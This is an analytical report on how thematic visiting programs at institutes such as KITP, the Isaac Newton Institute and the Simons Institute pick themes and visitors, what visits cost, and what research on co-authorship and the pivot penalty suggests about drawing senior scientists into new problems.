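# Thematic visiting programs as a way to draw senior scientists into new problems

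## What a thematic visiting program is, and how its theme and visitors are chosen

In a thematic visiting program, a research institute hosts scientists from elsewhere for weeks or months to work on one chosen subject. The institute provides offices, blackboards, housing and a light timetable of talks. Visitors keep their posts and salaries at their home institutions and return when the program ends. The format suits mathematicians and theoretical physicists because they need little equipment and do much of their work in conversation. Theoretical computer scientists have since adopted it.

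The main argument for these programs is the research that visitors do while they are there. Some backers also hope that a few weeks with new colleagues will change what a scientist works on afterwards. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara has been funded largely by the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American public funder of basic research. According to the abstract of an earlier NSF grant, which Grantome reproduces, the institute enables participants to "change direction and develop expertise in new fields". That is a much larger promise for a senior scientist than for a doctoral student. A senior scientist here means a researcher with tenure or an equivalent permanent post and an established line of work.

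### Three institutes

KITP is the oldest of the three institutes that serve as models here. It grew out of a proposal by four physics professors at the University of California, Santa Barbara, which won an NSF grant of $1 million a year (KITP, 2020). It dates from 1979 and in 2002 became the first institute to bear the Kavli name (KITP, 2020). Its programs last from one to four months, and two or more usually overlap. KITP's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 13 programs for 2024–25, the smallest with 20 participants and the largest with 133. Together they had 772 participants, 43 percent of them from outside the United States. NSF supplied $3.9 million of that year's $6.15 million operating income, and private foundations supplied nearly all the rest.

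The Isaac Newton Institute (INI) in Cambridge, England, opened in July 1992 and covers all of mathematics and its applications. Its principal sponsor is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, which had just granted it substantial extra money over five years, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2020-2021* (2021). According to *Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (Abrahams, 2019), written while Abrahams was its director, programs ran from four weeks to six months, two or three at a time, each with 20 to 30 people in the building. A typical year brought over 500 program participants and 1,500 people who came only for workshops, for a total of about 25,000 participant-days. If the workshop visitors stayed five days each, or 7,500 days in total, the program participants stayed about 35 days on average.

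The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing, the youngest, opened at the University of California, Berkeley in July 2012 with $60 million from the Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science. Its programs normally last a semester. Two usually run at the same time, each with 60 to 70 long-term visitors, who stay for several weeks or more. The institute has begun to vary the length of its programs. In this year's call for proposals, Kannan (2026), the institute's associate director, also invited plans for one-year programs and shorter summer clusters, and for the first time offered a short intensive program during the semester.

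### From proposal to last day

Every program starts with organizers, whom KITP calls coordinators. They propose the program and then invite most of its visitors. They have to begin early. For a program in 2027–28, KITP's *Submit a Program Pre-Proposal* set a deadline of October 17, 2025, with the advisory board to decide in February 2026. By the deadline, the organizers needed a title, a one-page argument and three or four colleagues willing to run the program. They also had to name about twenty scientists of the sort they hoped to attract, without contacting any of them, so that the board could picture the program.

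Subfield committees of the board read the pre-proposals from December, and by early January KITP told the organizers whether to write a full proposal. A full proposal contains a scientific case of at most three pages and firm commitments from at least three organizers, since one of them must be in residence at all times. KITP also asks, in its *Program Proposal Guidelines*, for "a sense that the community agrees this program is a good idea". Organizers usually get it by sending the draft to colleagues, asking whether it leaves out a vital subfield, and counting how many would be interested in staying three weeks or longer. KITP's *About Us*, an older page, mentions contacting up to 100 possible participants. The board has 17 members. It reviews 30 to 40 proposals a year and picks 10 to 12, according to KITP's *Annual Report 2024* (2024).

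Once the board approves a program, the organizers write to the people they want, advertise, read the publication lists of applicants they do not know, and recommend whom to invite and for which weeks. Invitations go out six to twelve months ahead and always cover whole weeks. KITP's *Program Policies and Planning Guide* sets a target of 27 long-term participants in an average week, where long-term means three weeks or more. Under the guide, organizers should limit visitors on shorter stays to about two a week and press for visits of at least three weeks, ideally six. Eight to ten of the long-term participants are "key" people whom the organizers had already chosen when they wrote the proposal.

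The Simons Institute opens its programs with a boot camp, several days of tutorials that give people from different backgrounds a common vocabulary. SLMath, another mathematics institute in Berkeley, similarly starts each program with introductory workshops for the wider mathematical community, according to its *Propose a Program*. A 2021 program at INI on asymptotics (the study of approximations that improve as some quantity becomes very large or very small) brought together applied mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who used different terms for overlapping ideas. To get the two groups talking, the organizers began with a week-long summer school and then held seminars twice a week, largely online because of the pandemic. Visitors new to a subject may get more from such tutorials than from the research talks that follow, though those who already know it can skip them without much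 loss.

After the opening, fewer events are scheduled. KITP allows no more than one or two formal talks a day, and its 14-week program *What is Particle Theory?* had 107 talks, or about three every two working days. Visitors are free for the rest of the day. Week-long workshops or a four-day conference break up the quieter periods and bring in people who cannot leave home for long, including experimentalists with laboratories to run. Visitors arrive and leave in different weeks, so most of the 133 participants in *What is Particle Theory?* could have met only a fraction of the others. At 27 in residence per week, the average stay would have been under three weeks. Some programs close with a summary workshop.

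### How it differs from a conference, a sabbatical and a grant

KITP's conferences fit 35 to 40 talks into four days, even with a third of each slot set aside for questions. At that pace, people can learn what others have found, but they can hardly start a joint calculation, get stuck, and try again the following week. KITP runs conferences alongside about three-quarters of its programs, and program visitors make up 30 to 50 percent of the audience. The conferences drew a larger share of experimentalists in 2024–25, at 35 percent compared with 18 percent in the programs.

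A professor on sabbatical has leave from their university, usually for a semester or a year, and decides where to go and what to do. Many use the time to finish old work. A thematic program sets the subject in advance and brings together people who study it. Scientists often attend one during a sabbatical, because a stay of two or three months is hard to arrange in a term with teaching. The Simons Foundation funded a visiting scientist scheme at KITP that, according to UC Santa Barbara's announcement, supplements the sabbatical support visitors get from their own universities.

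A research grant funds a scientist who has already persuaded reviewers of a specific plan. It pays for students, equipment and time over several years. A thematic program doesn't require such a plan from visitors, so they can try out an unfamiliar subject more easily. However, it gives them no money to continue that work after the program ends.

### Who steers

Funders pay for these institutes, but scientists choose the themes. KITP is "largely peer-managed", according to the abstract of its current NSF grant, reproduced in HigherGov's *Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics*. Its board members come from physics departments around the world and serve three-year terms. At INI, a panel of leading mathematicians selects programs based on scientific merit, the likelihood of a breakthrough, reach within or across disciplines, and the quality of the people involved.

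An advantage of this arrangement is that the judges know the field and will not approve a ten-week program on an idea they think is empty. But it also makes approval harder for a problem that few people yet work on. KITP's board tends to ask, among other things, whether the time is ripe, whether the organizers will attract the community, and whether that community is "large enough to populate the program". A new problem may have no such community. KITP also expects organizers to be recognized leaders in their fields. The *Call for Proposals* from the Simons Center for Geometry and Physics (SCGP) at Stony Brook, New York, states more bluntly that an activity without leaders as organizers or central participants lacks the senior leadership it needs to succeed.

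To get a program on a neglected problem, a foundation needs, besides money, two or three scientists whom the selection panel already respects and who care enough about the problem to spend two years preparing the program. One example is AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems, including those more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Its backers would like senior mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers to take up its problems, but nearly all of these researchers made their names on something else.

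Organizing a program quickly also depends on having the right people already in place. When Covid-19 arrived, INI put together a program on the dynamics of pandemics in what it called record time and started it online in May 2020. It could do so because the organizers could call on a community that INI's programs on epidemic modelling in 1993, 2013 and 2014 had helped to build. For urgent topics, KITP runs rapid response workshops. It accepts proposals for these at any time and brings a small group together within six months, for one to three weeks. One workshop, in November 2024, brought together twenty people to work on a newly detected background of gravitational waves, a surprise that came from an established field.

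Funders do have some leeway. KITP's director is charged with seeking ideas from communities the institute has not yet hosted. A donor can also pay for visitors to join existing programs. Carl Feinberg, a longtime KITP supporter, funds a five-year initiative in particle theory. In 2023–24 it brought particle theorists, for a week each, into programs on quantum measurement, deep learning and string theory. Nobody had to persuade the board that a new community could fill a building. Even so, a Santa Barbara physics professor, Nathaniel Craig, leads the initiative, and a week is much shorter than what KITP considers a long-term stay.

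### Why most visitors already know the subject

An insider is a visitor who already worked on the program's subject, and a newcomer is one who had published nothing on it before the program began. If a program aims to draw senior scientists into a new problem, its success can be judged only from what newcomers do, but the usual way of choosing visitors puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

Selection can favor specialists even if no one at these institutes dislikes newcomers. An applicant to a KITP program describes their main research areas and links to up to three representative papers. The organizers then judge how much the applicant can contribute to the program's subject, along with their ability to talk across fields and availability for a long stay. A specialist can send papers on the subject, but the organizers have to guess what a distinguished outsider would contribute. KITP generally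 receives more applications than it can accept, so an organizer who gives a place to a newcomer turns away someone who could have given a good talk on the first day. KITP's older figures put the usual acceptance rate between 50 and 70 percent, and at one in three for the most selective programs.

Organizers also know insiders personally. They name twenty of them in the pre-proposal, ask dozens more about a long stay, and recruit the key participants first because running the program without them would be embarrassing. In an article on KITP's website about the Kavli Foundation's support, KITP director Lars Bildsten described the institute's method as convening "everyone who is actively working on a problem" and letting them argue for months. This works well for a problem that already has specialists, but the program will include few people who are new to the problem and could be drawn into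 it.

Selection panels like programs that join separate communities, and nearly everyone in such a program is an insider to one half of the subject and a newcomer to the other. KITP's 2024 program on viruses and immune systems drew on two groups that, by the institute's account, do not usually meet. A physicist who models immune responses was at home in one part of the discussion and a beginner in the other. Who counts as a newcomer therefore depends on how broadly the subject is defined. Craig, an organizer of *What is Particle Theory?*, had worked on particle theory for years. According to KITP, his current work on the S-matrix bootstrap, a way of working out how particles scatter from general principles such as causality, began with a long conversation after a talk at the program. He is an insider if the subject is particle theory, but looks much more like a newcomer if it is the bootstrap.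 A study that defines subjects narrowly will find more people who moved than one that defines them broadly, but many of them will have moved only a short way.

Institutes can also reserve places for people whom the organizers would not have picked. The KITP Fellows scheme is for physics and astronomy faculty at teaching-intensive American colleges and universities that serve minority students. It pays for travel and housing and, unusually, adds an honorarium of $2,000 a week for a stay of six to eight weeks, according to KITP. One past fellow, Nishant Agarwal of the University of Massachusetts Lowell, advised later fellows to join in the discussions because a program may not bear directly on their own research. The scheme takes only five to seven people a year and exists to support teachers with heavy course loads, but a funder who wanted newcomers could use the same design, paying for a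 fixed number of places and having someone other than the organizers fill them.

### Money and the length of stay

Institutes seldom pay salaries to senior visitors, who already have their own. KITP helps with housing instead. According to its *Housing and Financial Support*, the institute pays lodging bills directly for visitors in its residence and reimburses others up to a limit. Its travel budget is "very limited", and visitors should cover fares from their own resources if they can. INI has its own flats for visitors and had 24 of them rebuilt in 2018 and 2019.

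Extra money goes mostly toward helping important participants stay longer. The Simons Foundation gave INI a fellowship program that, according to the foundation's *Isaac Newton Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, offers key participants, including organizers, enhanced support so that they stay longer than they otherwise would. INI's Rothschild fellowships support one keynote participant in each program. Since 2019, the Kirk fellowships, made possible by a £250,000 donation, have supported one additional senior mathematician per program from an under-represented group.

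These schemes sensibly assume that practical obstacles keep senior people away. A professor with two children who wants to spend two months in Santa Barbara needs childcare and an apartment with a second bedroom, not a higher salary. KITP's Family Fund made 90 awards in 2023–24, averaging $1,875 each. Kaitlin Kratter, an astrophysicist with a young child, credited it with letting her organize a program and attend for the full two months, which is a long stay for less than $2,000. But the fellowships at INI go to key participants and keynote figures, so they lengthen the stays of people who, almost by definition, already know the subject. The same package would be better suited to changing what people work on if it were offered to newcomers.

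### The ladder of outcomes

This report distinguishes four outcomes, from easiest to hardest, because institutes report the easier ones, even when they hope for the harder ones. The first is attendance, which means that a scientist came and stayed. The second is a first paper on the program's subject. The third is that the subject takes up a continuing share of the scientist's work, which this report calls a durable change if the share is substantial three or more years after the program. The fourth is that the scientist brings others into the subject, with doctoral students who write theses on it and grants that fund it.

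The levels of involvement differ in how much commitment they require from the visitor. An afternoon's conversation can lead to a paper with a colleague who knows the subject and does the parts that require long experience. A scientist who keeps working on the subject for three years has to give up time on something else. Taking on students and grants is a commitment to other people, who will suffer if the senior scientist loses interest.

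Most of the published numbers are weak evidence that visitors took up new problems. Abrahams counted about 350 papers since 2014 that acknowledged INI, a respectable total for an institute with almost no permanent researchers, but the count does not separate a first paper in a new subject from the latest in a long series. KITP credited each program participant with two new collaborations in 2024–25 and two to three the year before, but a new collaboration may be between two specialists on a problem both had studied for a decade. None of these counts compares visitors with similar scientists who stayed at home. People who accept such invitations may already have been readier to change subject, which makes it difficult to tell how much the programs influenced them.

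### What a visitor-day costs

A visitor-day is one visitor in residence for one day, and it measures a program's size better than a head count. KITP's *About Us* page reports about 23,500 visitor-days a year and an average program visit of 36 days, which would make about 650 visits. These figures date from at least 2020, when KITP gave the same ones for a Kavli meeting. The abstract of the current NSF grant, awarded in 2023, gives 24,000 visitor-days in a typical year and 68 visitors at any one time. These two numbers are consistent, since 68 people for 50 weeks makes 23,800 visitor-days.

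Newer records from KITP's residence suggest that visits are now shorter than the 36-day average. In 2024–25 it housed 801 visitors for 14,920 nights, or under 19 nights each. The year before, 746 visitors stayed an average of 19 nights; 320 of them stayed less than two weeks and only 103 stayed more than a month. The residence does not house everyone, and it may include some conference attendees. But KITP places most of its long-term visitors there and takes short-term ones when it has room, so the residence should, if anything, overrepresent long stays. A typical visit to KITP now probably lasts closer to three weeks than five. Arguments based on the benefits of long immersion therefore need to be checked against how long people actually stayed.

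KITP spent $4.8 million in 2024–25 on programs, conferences and support staff. That is $200 for each of the 24,000 visitor-days, or about $320 for each of the 14,920 nights in the residence. The true daily cost is probably between the two, which would put the institute's cost for a 36-day visit between $7,200 and $11,600. These figures exclude the visitor's salary and the residence itself, which the investor Charlie Munger paid for with a $65 million gift. A professor earning $180,000 a year, for example, costs the home university nearly $500 a day, so the largest contributor to a senior scientist's visit is usually an employer that had no say in the theme.

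At the same rates, a ten-week program with KITP's target of 27 long-term participants has 1,890 visitor-days and costs roughly $380,000 to $600,000. The organizers can use those days to host about 52 people for 36 days each or about 100 people for 19. To take invented figures, suppose a quarter of the 52 visitors on the longer stays are newcomers, and two of those 13 are still working on the subject three years later. Each lasting change of subject then cost between $190,000 and $300,000, if one credits the program with both changes and puts no value on what the insiders achieved. Because the program's costs and visitor-days are roughly known, the cost per change depends almost entirely on how many newcomers the organizers invite and how many of them stay with the subject.

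## What an extended stay does to a visitor's research

A stay at an institute can move a scientist toward a new subject in four ways. It frees the visitor from teaching and administration. It lets them learn quickly, from tutorials and by asking experts in nearby offices. It exposes them to many open problems, some of which may suit methods they already have, and it introduces them to possible co-authors. Researchers have studied new co-authorships with experiments and large data sets. The evidence on the other three is thinner, and much of it comes from watching groups at work.

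### Ten weeks for one newcomer

A hypothetical probabilist of fifty has spent her career on branching processes, which model populations whose members each leave a random number of offspring. She has tenure, three doctoral students and two unfinished papers. She accepts a place in a ten-week program on how viruses evolve inside a patient, a subject she has never published on.

The visitor spends her first week in tutorials. She learns what virologists can measure and what they have to guess, and by Friday she can follow most of a research talk. After that she can take her questions to people who know the answers. She wonders why, in every model she sees, each infected cell produces the same number of new viruses. A postdoc tells her over coffee that modelers assume this for convenience and that the data contradict it. Learning this from papers might have taken her a week, since authors seldom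 explain an assumption that everyone in their field shares.

Visitors arrive in different weeks, so someone who comes in week four misses the tutorials. A senior scientist may also dislike asking elementary questions in front of people half her age. There is some encouraging evidence on status from synthesis working groups, in which 6 to 20 people from several disciplines meet for a few days at a time over two or three years. *Do synthesis centers synthesize?* (Hackett, Leahey and colleagues, 2021) mainly compares the topics of such groups' papers with those of other papers, but it also draws on several years of ethnographic observation. The observers saw younger scientists speak to senior ones as equals. Group members criticized ideas sharply, which the observers called "peer review on the fly", and switched quickly between proposing ideas and picking them apart, yet the groups held together.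 A newcomer in such a group learns within minutes that an idea is wrong. However, the leaders of these groups choose members partly for their personal qualities and readiness to collaborate, so the same frankness may not develop among a few dozen visitors who have little in common beyond working in the same building.

From the second week, the probabilist has at most one or two talks a day, and none of the lectures, hiring committee work or department meetings she would have had at home. She can choose whether to spend the free hours on viruses. Her students still expect a weekly call, and the quiet and distance from home would also help her finish her half of a paper on branching processes, which a colleague is waiting for.

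Hackett and colleagues list insulation from daily distraction and routine among the operating principles of synthesis centers, which host groups that meet to work on one question their members have agreed on. Their work gives little idea of how much a term without teaching would do by itself, because visitors to a thematic program set their own agendas, and because Hackett and colleagues could not separate the effect of a quiet place from that of an exciting question and well-chosen colleagues.

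In the third week, a virologist complains at lunch that he cannot calculate the chance that a drug-resistant mutant appears before treatment clears an infection, because a few infected cells release most of the new viruses. A probabilist recognizes this as a branching process with very uneven numbers of offspring, and within two days she has a formula for the simplest case. She has an advantage over virologists on this problem, though she could not compete with them in the rest of their field. She also has a reason to look for problems close to her own methods, because papers further from an author's earlier work tend to have less citation impact, a pattern known as the pivot penalty.

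A newcomer could spend ten weeks without hearing a problem suited to her methods, because insiders tend to talk about their current work, which they usually chose to suit their own. A problem can also suit a visitor too well. A probabilist, for example, can solve it as an exercise in branching processes, publish the result and go home without changing the direction of her research.

She needs the virologist for the next step, because he knows which simplifications would make the formula useless. They work together through weeks four and five, and then his stay ends. In week seven they find that the formula does not fit his patient data, and they have to resolve the mismatch by video call. She leaves in week ten with half a draft, a co-author and several further questions, which is a good result for a newcomer. If he had come for only a week, they might not have got much further than a first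 conversation.

### How topics pass between co-authors

Large publication databases can show how often scientists take up a topic after working with someone who already knows it. *Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) uses data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. It covers twenty topics from physics, computer science, and biology and medicine, using papers from 1990 to 2022 with at most thirty authors.

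For each topic, the researchers chose a reference year and compared the period before it with an equally long period after it. Anyone who published on the topic in the first period counted as "active". They then looked for people who had written with an active author but had never published on the topic themselves. Suppose a dark matter physicist writes a paper about detectors with a colleague who has never published on dark matter. The colleague is a candidate, and counts as switching if they publish their first dark matter paper in the second period. The researchers repeated this for 10 to 23 reference years per topic.

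Researchers rarely took up a topic if none of their co-authors were active in it. Those with one contact, meaning one joint paper with an active colleague, were much more likely to switch to it. The chance kept rising with more contacts, including further papers with the same colleague, but most of the increase came from the first few.

To test whether contacts reinforce each other, the team calculated how often people would switch if each contact had the same independent chance *p* of producing a switch. With *k* contacts, the probability of a switch is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, so if *p* were 2 percent, three contacts would give 5.9 percent. In most of the twenty topics, people switched more often than this formula predicts, so contacts there seem to reinforce each other. In fluid dynamics and statistical physics they switched less often, and in three other topics the team could not distinguish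 the observed rate from the predicted one. If the pattern holds for visitors, it is a reason to place a newcomer among many specialists rather than with one. But the study counted only joint papers as contacts, and a ten-week visit may lead to only one or two.

It also mattered who the contact was. In all twenty topics, people who had worked with the most productive tenth of active authors were more likely to switch than those who had worked with the least productive tenth, and more likely to write their first paper on the topic with that same person. Among the prominent authors, however, those who wrote with many people at once had less effect on each of them. Venturini and colleagues call this dilution, and suggest that contact with each collaborator weakens as the number grows. An organizer might conclude that a productive specialist with time to spare will do more for a newcomer than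 a famous one whose time is divided among many people.

A single paper counts as a switch, so a statistician who contributes a test to one dark matter paper has switched, even if she never thinks about dark matter again. This is only the second rung on the ladder of outcomes. Statistical physics is also so broad that many physicists could enter it without changing their work much. It had about 110,000 active authors in an average first period, compared with under 6,000 for gravitational waves. The study also does not separate senior scientists from doctoral students, who often start new topics.

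Finding partners may be particularly hard for senior scientists. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, studied 3,420 authors who had each published at least 50 papers in the journals of the American Physical Society. They grouped each author's papers into topics by shared references and checked which earlier co-authors joined the author's next new topic. About 11 percent of all earlier co-authors did, compared with 25 percent of those who had written with the author in the past two years. Both shares fell as the author's career went on. A physicist who takes up a new topic late in a career therefore does so without most earlier collaborators, and a thematic program could supply new ones. The figures cover only people who did start new topics, so they cannot show how many others kept to their existing topics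 because they lacked a partner.

### Influence or similarity

People tend to work with others who resemble them, which sociologists call homophily. This could also explain the link between co-authors and new topics. Suppose the probabilist had been reading about viruses on her own for a year. She would be more likely to start a collaboration with a virologist, on any subject, and also more likely to publish on viruses later. A database would show a contact followed by a switch, even if the virologist had no influence on her. It would also show more switching among people with more contacts, because those who were already most interested in viruses would get to know the most virologists.

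Venturini and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Their design avoids one obvious version of the problem by not counting joint papers on the topic itself as contacts. But a database doesn't record what people were curious about before they published.

Thematic programs also face a selection effect, because the people who accept an invitation may already have been more willing to change subject than those who did not attend. Researchers can compare visitors with people of the same age, field and publication record who stayed at home, but they cannot match them on private curiosity. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who meets whom.

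### Experiments on meeting

In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) describe a randomized experiment they ran at Harvard Medical School. The school was offering up to $800,000 for pilot projects that applied advanced medical imaging to unmet clinical needs. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia, held from January 31 to February 2, 2012. Each evening, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of four rooms. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters of their own ideas while the others walked around, and then they switched. Of the 402 attendees, 73 percent held faculty appointments. Attendees had until March 8 to apply.

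Among roughly 20,000 pairs who came on the same evening but sat in different rooms, 33 applied together, or 0.16 percent. Among 6,700 pairs who shared a room, 19 did, or 0.28 percent. If sharing a room had no effect, one would expect 11, so it produced about eight extra pairs. This 75 percent increase is very uncertain, and Boudreau and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 112 percent. Their basic estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, which is hard to reconcile with an interval that excludes zero.

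The posters introduced participants to open problems as well as possible co-authors. Each stated the person's question, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed, so together the posters listed problems and the skills missing to solve them. After the symposia, every participant received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Since people in different rooms had the same list, the extra applications seem to have come from meeting in person. An institute that only circulated a list of open problems would probably get fewer collaborations.

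The trial gives little reason to expect visitors to change subjects. Sharing a room mainly affected pairs from the same clinical area, such as two neurologists, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35 to 0.94 percent. It had no detectable effect on pairs from different areas. It also helped pairs of one imaging specialist and one clinician no more than other pairs, although the grants existed partly to bring those two groups together. Boudreau and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that moving to another clinical area is so difficult that an interesting idea from there may not be worth pursuing. That would apply to almost any senior specialist. They counted only grant applications and did not track the applicants' later publications.

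Four members of the Harvard team later studied how much two scientists need to have in common. In *Engineering serendipity*, Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) varied the chances of face-to-face encounters among 15,817 pairs of scientists at a medical symposium and recorded how people interacted using wearable sensors. In the team's summary for managers, Guinan, Ganguli and colleagues (2021) reported that scientists were more likely to learn from each other and collaborate well when they shared some interests, but that people in the same field might see each other as competitors. The probabilist and the virologist fit this description well, since they share an interest in how populations grow but don't compete for grants. A newcomer who shares nothing with the insiders would get less out of meeting them, and tutorials may help mainly by giving the two sides something to talk about.

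A cancelled conference allowed a larger test. In 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans because of Hurricane Isaac, less than 48 hours before the start. The program had already been published, so *Lost in the Storm* (Campos, Leon and McQuillin, 2018) could compare the people who would have attended with participants in the association's three previous meetings. To allow for general trends, it also used data from another political science conference that went ahead every year. It counted papers that participants wrote together from one to about four years after each meeting, leaving out pairs with a joint paper at that meeting.

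Across all the meetings, 15.6 percent of participants later wrote with someone else from the same meeting. The cancellation lowered that chance by 2.4 percentage points, a relative fall of about 16 percent. The clearest losses were collaborations between people at different universities. But Campos and colleagues detected no fall in the total number of papers participants published or in the number of new co-authors they found. People who missed the meeting seem to have written with someone else instead. If the same is true of thematic programs, a visit may change whom a scientist works with more than how much they produce. That could still satisfy a funder who wants to move people into a new subject, provided the new partner works on that subject.

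The study is less clear on whether meetings connect people across subjects. In the full sample, the cancellation roughly halved collaborations between people with papers in the same conference theme, but had no significant effect on collaborations across themes. Campos and colleagues concluded that conferences mainly bring together people who already work on closely related topics. But when they analyzed only people listed as sole authors, chairs or discussants, who were the most likely to attend, the fall within themes was smaller and not significant, while the fall across themes was larger and significant at the 10 percent level. These patterns conflict, so it would be unwise to rely on either, and a paper written with someone from another theme does not show that either author changed subject. Most participants were also much less established than the senior scientists whom institutes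 invite. The median participant had published nothing in the preceding five years in the journals that the researchers searched.

### A week or a month

KITP asks visitors to stay for at least three weeks, whereas the Harvard sessions lasted 90 minutes and the political science meeting would have lasted four days. Apparently nobody has measured whether a month's stay changes what a visitor works on afterwards more than a week's stay does.

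Comparing long-stay and short-stay visitors in an institute's own records would give a misleading estimate of the effect of a long stay. Key participants, who already know the subject, tend to stay longest. Among newcomers, those most interested will try hardest to arrange a long stay. Both groups would be more likely to work on the subject later even if the length of the stay made no difference.

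The four effects probably need different amounts of time. A visitor can meet a future collaborator in an evening and finish the tutorials in a week. The reason to stay a month is to try a problem rather than just hear about it, and to get some idea whether to continue. Some of this work takes even longer, as it did for the probabilist, who did not discover until week seven that her formula disagreed with the data.

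Several short meetings might do as well as one long stay. A synthesis group that met four times for five days each would use 20 days, about the same as the average stay of 19 nights in KITP's residence, but spread over two or three years. Between meetings, the members would have to keep the work going alongside their usual duties, which is good practice for continuing with a subject after the meetings end. A professor with a full teaching load can also get away for five days far more easily than for ten weeks.

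A funder could test the value of a longer stay by recruiting newcomers who are free for five weeks and randomly assigning them to stay for either one week or all five. If 10 percent of the short-stay group and 30 percent of the long-stay group were still working on the subject three years later, the trial would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, so several programs would have to take part. At KITP's rough cost of $200 to $320 per visitor-day, the extra four weeks for 60 people would cost between $340,000 and $540,000, about as much as one ten-week program.

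## What draws visitors back to their old problems

The probabilist flies home with half a draft on drug resistance, and on Monday she meets her three doctoral students, who are writing theses on branching processes. They could not change topic now without losing a year or more. She owes them regular supervision and, later, letters of recommendation to people who know the field. Her grant has two years left. Funders usually let scientists drift a little from their stated aims, but she has to report progress on those aims, and any renewal will depend on it.

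Suppose teaching and administration leave her 15 hours a week for research. If her students take six of those hours, and the grant and two unfinished papers take seven, she has two left for viruses. At the institute she might have spent 30 hours a week on them for ten weeks. At two hours a week, she would need almost three years to put in the same time.

Her colleagues pull her back too, without meaning to. Editors send her manuscripts on branching processes, and conference organizers invite her to talk about them. Referees in probability have read her for twenty years and trust her to fill a small gap in a proof, while referees at a virology journal have never heard of her. She is also better at the old subject, where an afternoon's work often yields a usable result.

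### Measuring how far a scientist has moved

Hill, Yin and colleagues tried to measure how much less a scientist's work achieves away from the area where they built their expertise. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, which *Nature* published in 2025, they infer a paper's subject from the journals in its reference list. They count how often a new paper refers to each journal, and how often the author's papers from the previous three years did so. Each set of counts forms a vector with one entry per journal. The size of the pivot, Φ, is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

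Φ = 1 − (new · old) / (|new| × |old|)

A paper scores 0 if it draws on the same journals in the same proportions as the author's earlier work, and 1 if it draws only on journals new to the author.

Suppose the probabilist's recent papers cited one probability journal 30 times, another 40 times and a virology journal never. Her new paper cites them 3, 4 and 12 times. The old vector is (30, 40, 0), with length 50, and the new one is (3, 4, 12), with length 13. The sum of the products of matching entries is 90 + 160 = 250, so the cosine is 250/650, or 0.38, and the pivot is 0.62. That score is ordinary, since the median for papers published in 2020 on subjects other than COVID-19 was 0.60 in an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024).

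The score also depends on how concentrated the references are. If her twelve virology references came from twelve different journals, the new vector's length would drop to about 6.1 and the pivot to 0.18, though the paper would be no closer to her old work. Counting by field avoids this problem. With probability as one field and virology as another, the pivot is 0.50 in both cases. When Hill and colleagues repeated their analysis with 154 fields in place of some 40,000 journals, only 5 percent of papers scored above 0.5, so the probabilist's paper would look exceptional by field even though it looks typical by journal. The penalty appeared on both measures, but a researcher can score 0.6 by journal without changing subject.

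Very large pivots could also be errors if the database had merged two people with the same name. To check for this, Hill and colleagues took ten authors with pivots above 0.95 and compared their papers by hand with CVs and online profiles. They confirmed all ten of the high-pivot papers and most of the 148 earlier ones.

### How far impact falls

The main results are based on 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents, according to Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields*, which summarizes a *Nature* editorial on the study. A paper counts as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5 percent for its field and year. Among papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4 percent were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest pivots.

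Some of this gap could arise because less successful researchers pivot more. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each paper with others by the same researcher. Papers with the smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits, and those with the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap shrinks from 5.2 points to 3.9, so differences between researchers seem to explain only about a quarter of it.

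The pattern held in 93 percent of fields and has grown steeper over five decades. Hill and colleagues found that high-pivot papers were even scarcer among the most cited 1 percent and 0.1 percent, so pivoting did not bring a greater chance of exceptional success. The highest-pivot papers were also 43 percent less likely than the lowest-pivot papers to be cited by a patent.

Senior scientists appear to face a slightly larger penalty than junior ones, but Hill and colleagues found a strong penalty at every career stage. It may start as early as doctoral admissions, where *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports a penalty for applicants who want to change discipline, even though they have little reputation to lose. A funder therefore cannot avoid the problem by inviting younger people. Tenured professors can withstand a few poorly cited papers, but a postdoc looking for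 a permanent job often cannot.

The penalty might arise because readers overlook newcomers or because newcomers do weaker work. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty was only about 28 percent less steep among papers that one person published in one journal, where the audience is the same, which suggests that readers are not the whole explanation. They also found that high-pivot papers tended to combine earlier work in unusual ways but drew little on the combinations that are standard in the literature. The probabilist's first formula had the same weakness. It was new to virologists, but she did not know which of its assumptions they would reject.

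Hill and colleagues used COVID-19 to study what happens when a new subject suddenly matters to everyone. They compared 83,000 papers on the disease with 2.63 million other papers from 2020, according to Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields*. Scientists who wrote about COVID-19 moved unusually far from their earlier work, with a median pivot of 0.82. The papers were too recent to have many citations, so the researchers rated each one by how often its journal had published hits.

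COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals on average, but the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, the worse the journal. The 45 percent of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots did worse than papers on other subjects with median or smaller pivots. High demand for a subject can therefore make up for much of the penalty for pivoting. Newcomers to a program on a neglected problem don't benefit from such demand, at least at first.

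### What citations leave out

Hill and colleagues compare papers within the same broad field and year, but a paper on a problem that only fifty people study has few potential citers, however good it is. The backers of a program meant to bring people to such a problem have already decided that it is worth more than its current audience suggests. They should therefore expect visitors to face a citation penalty, which does not show that the visitors chose badly.

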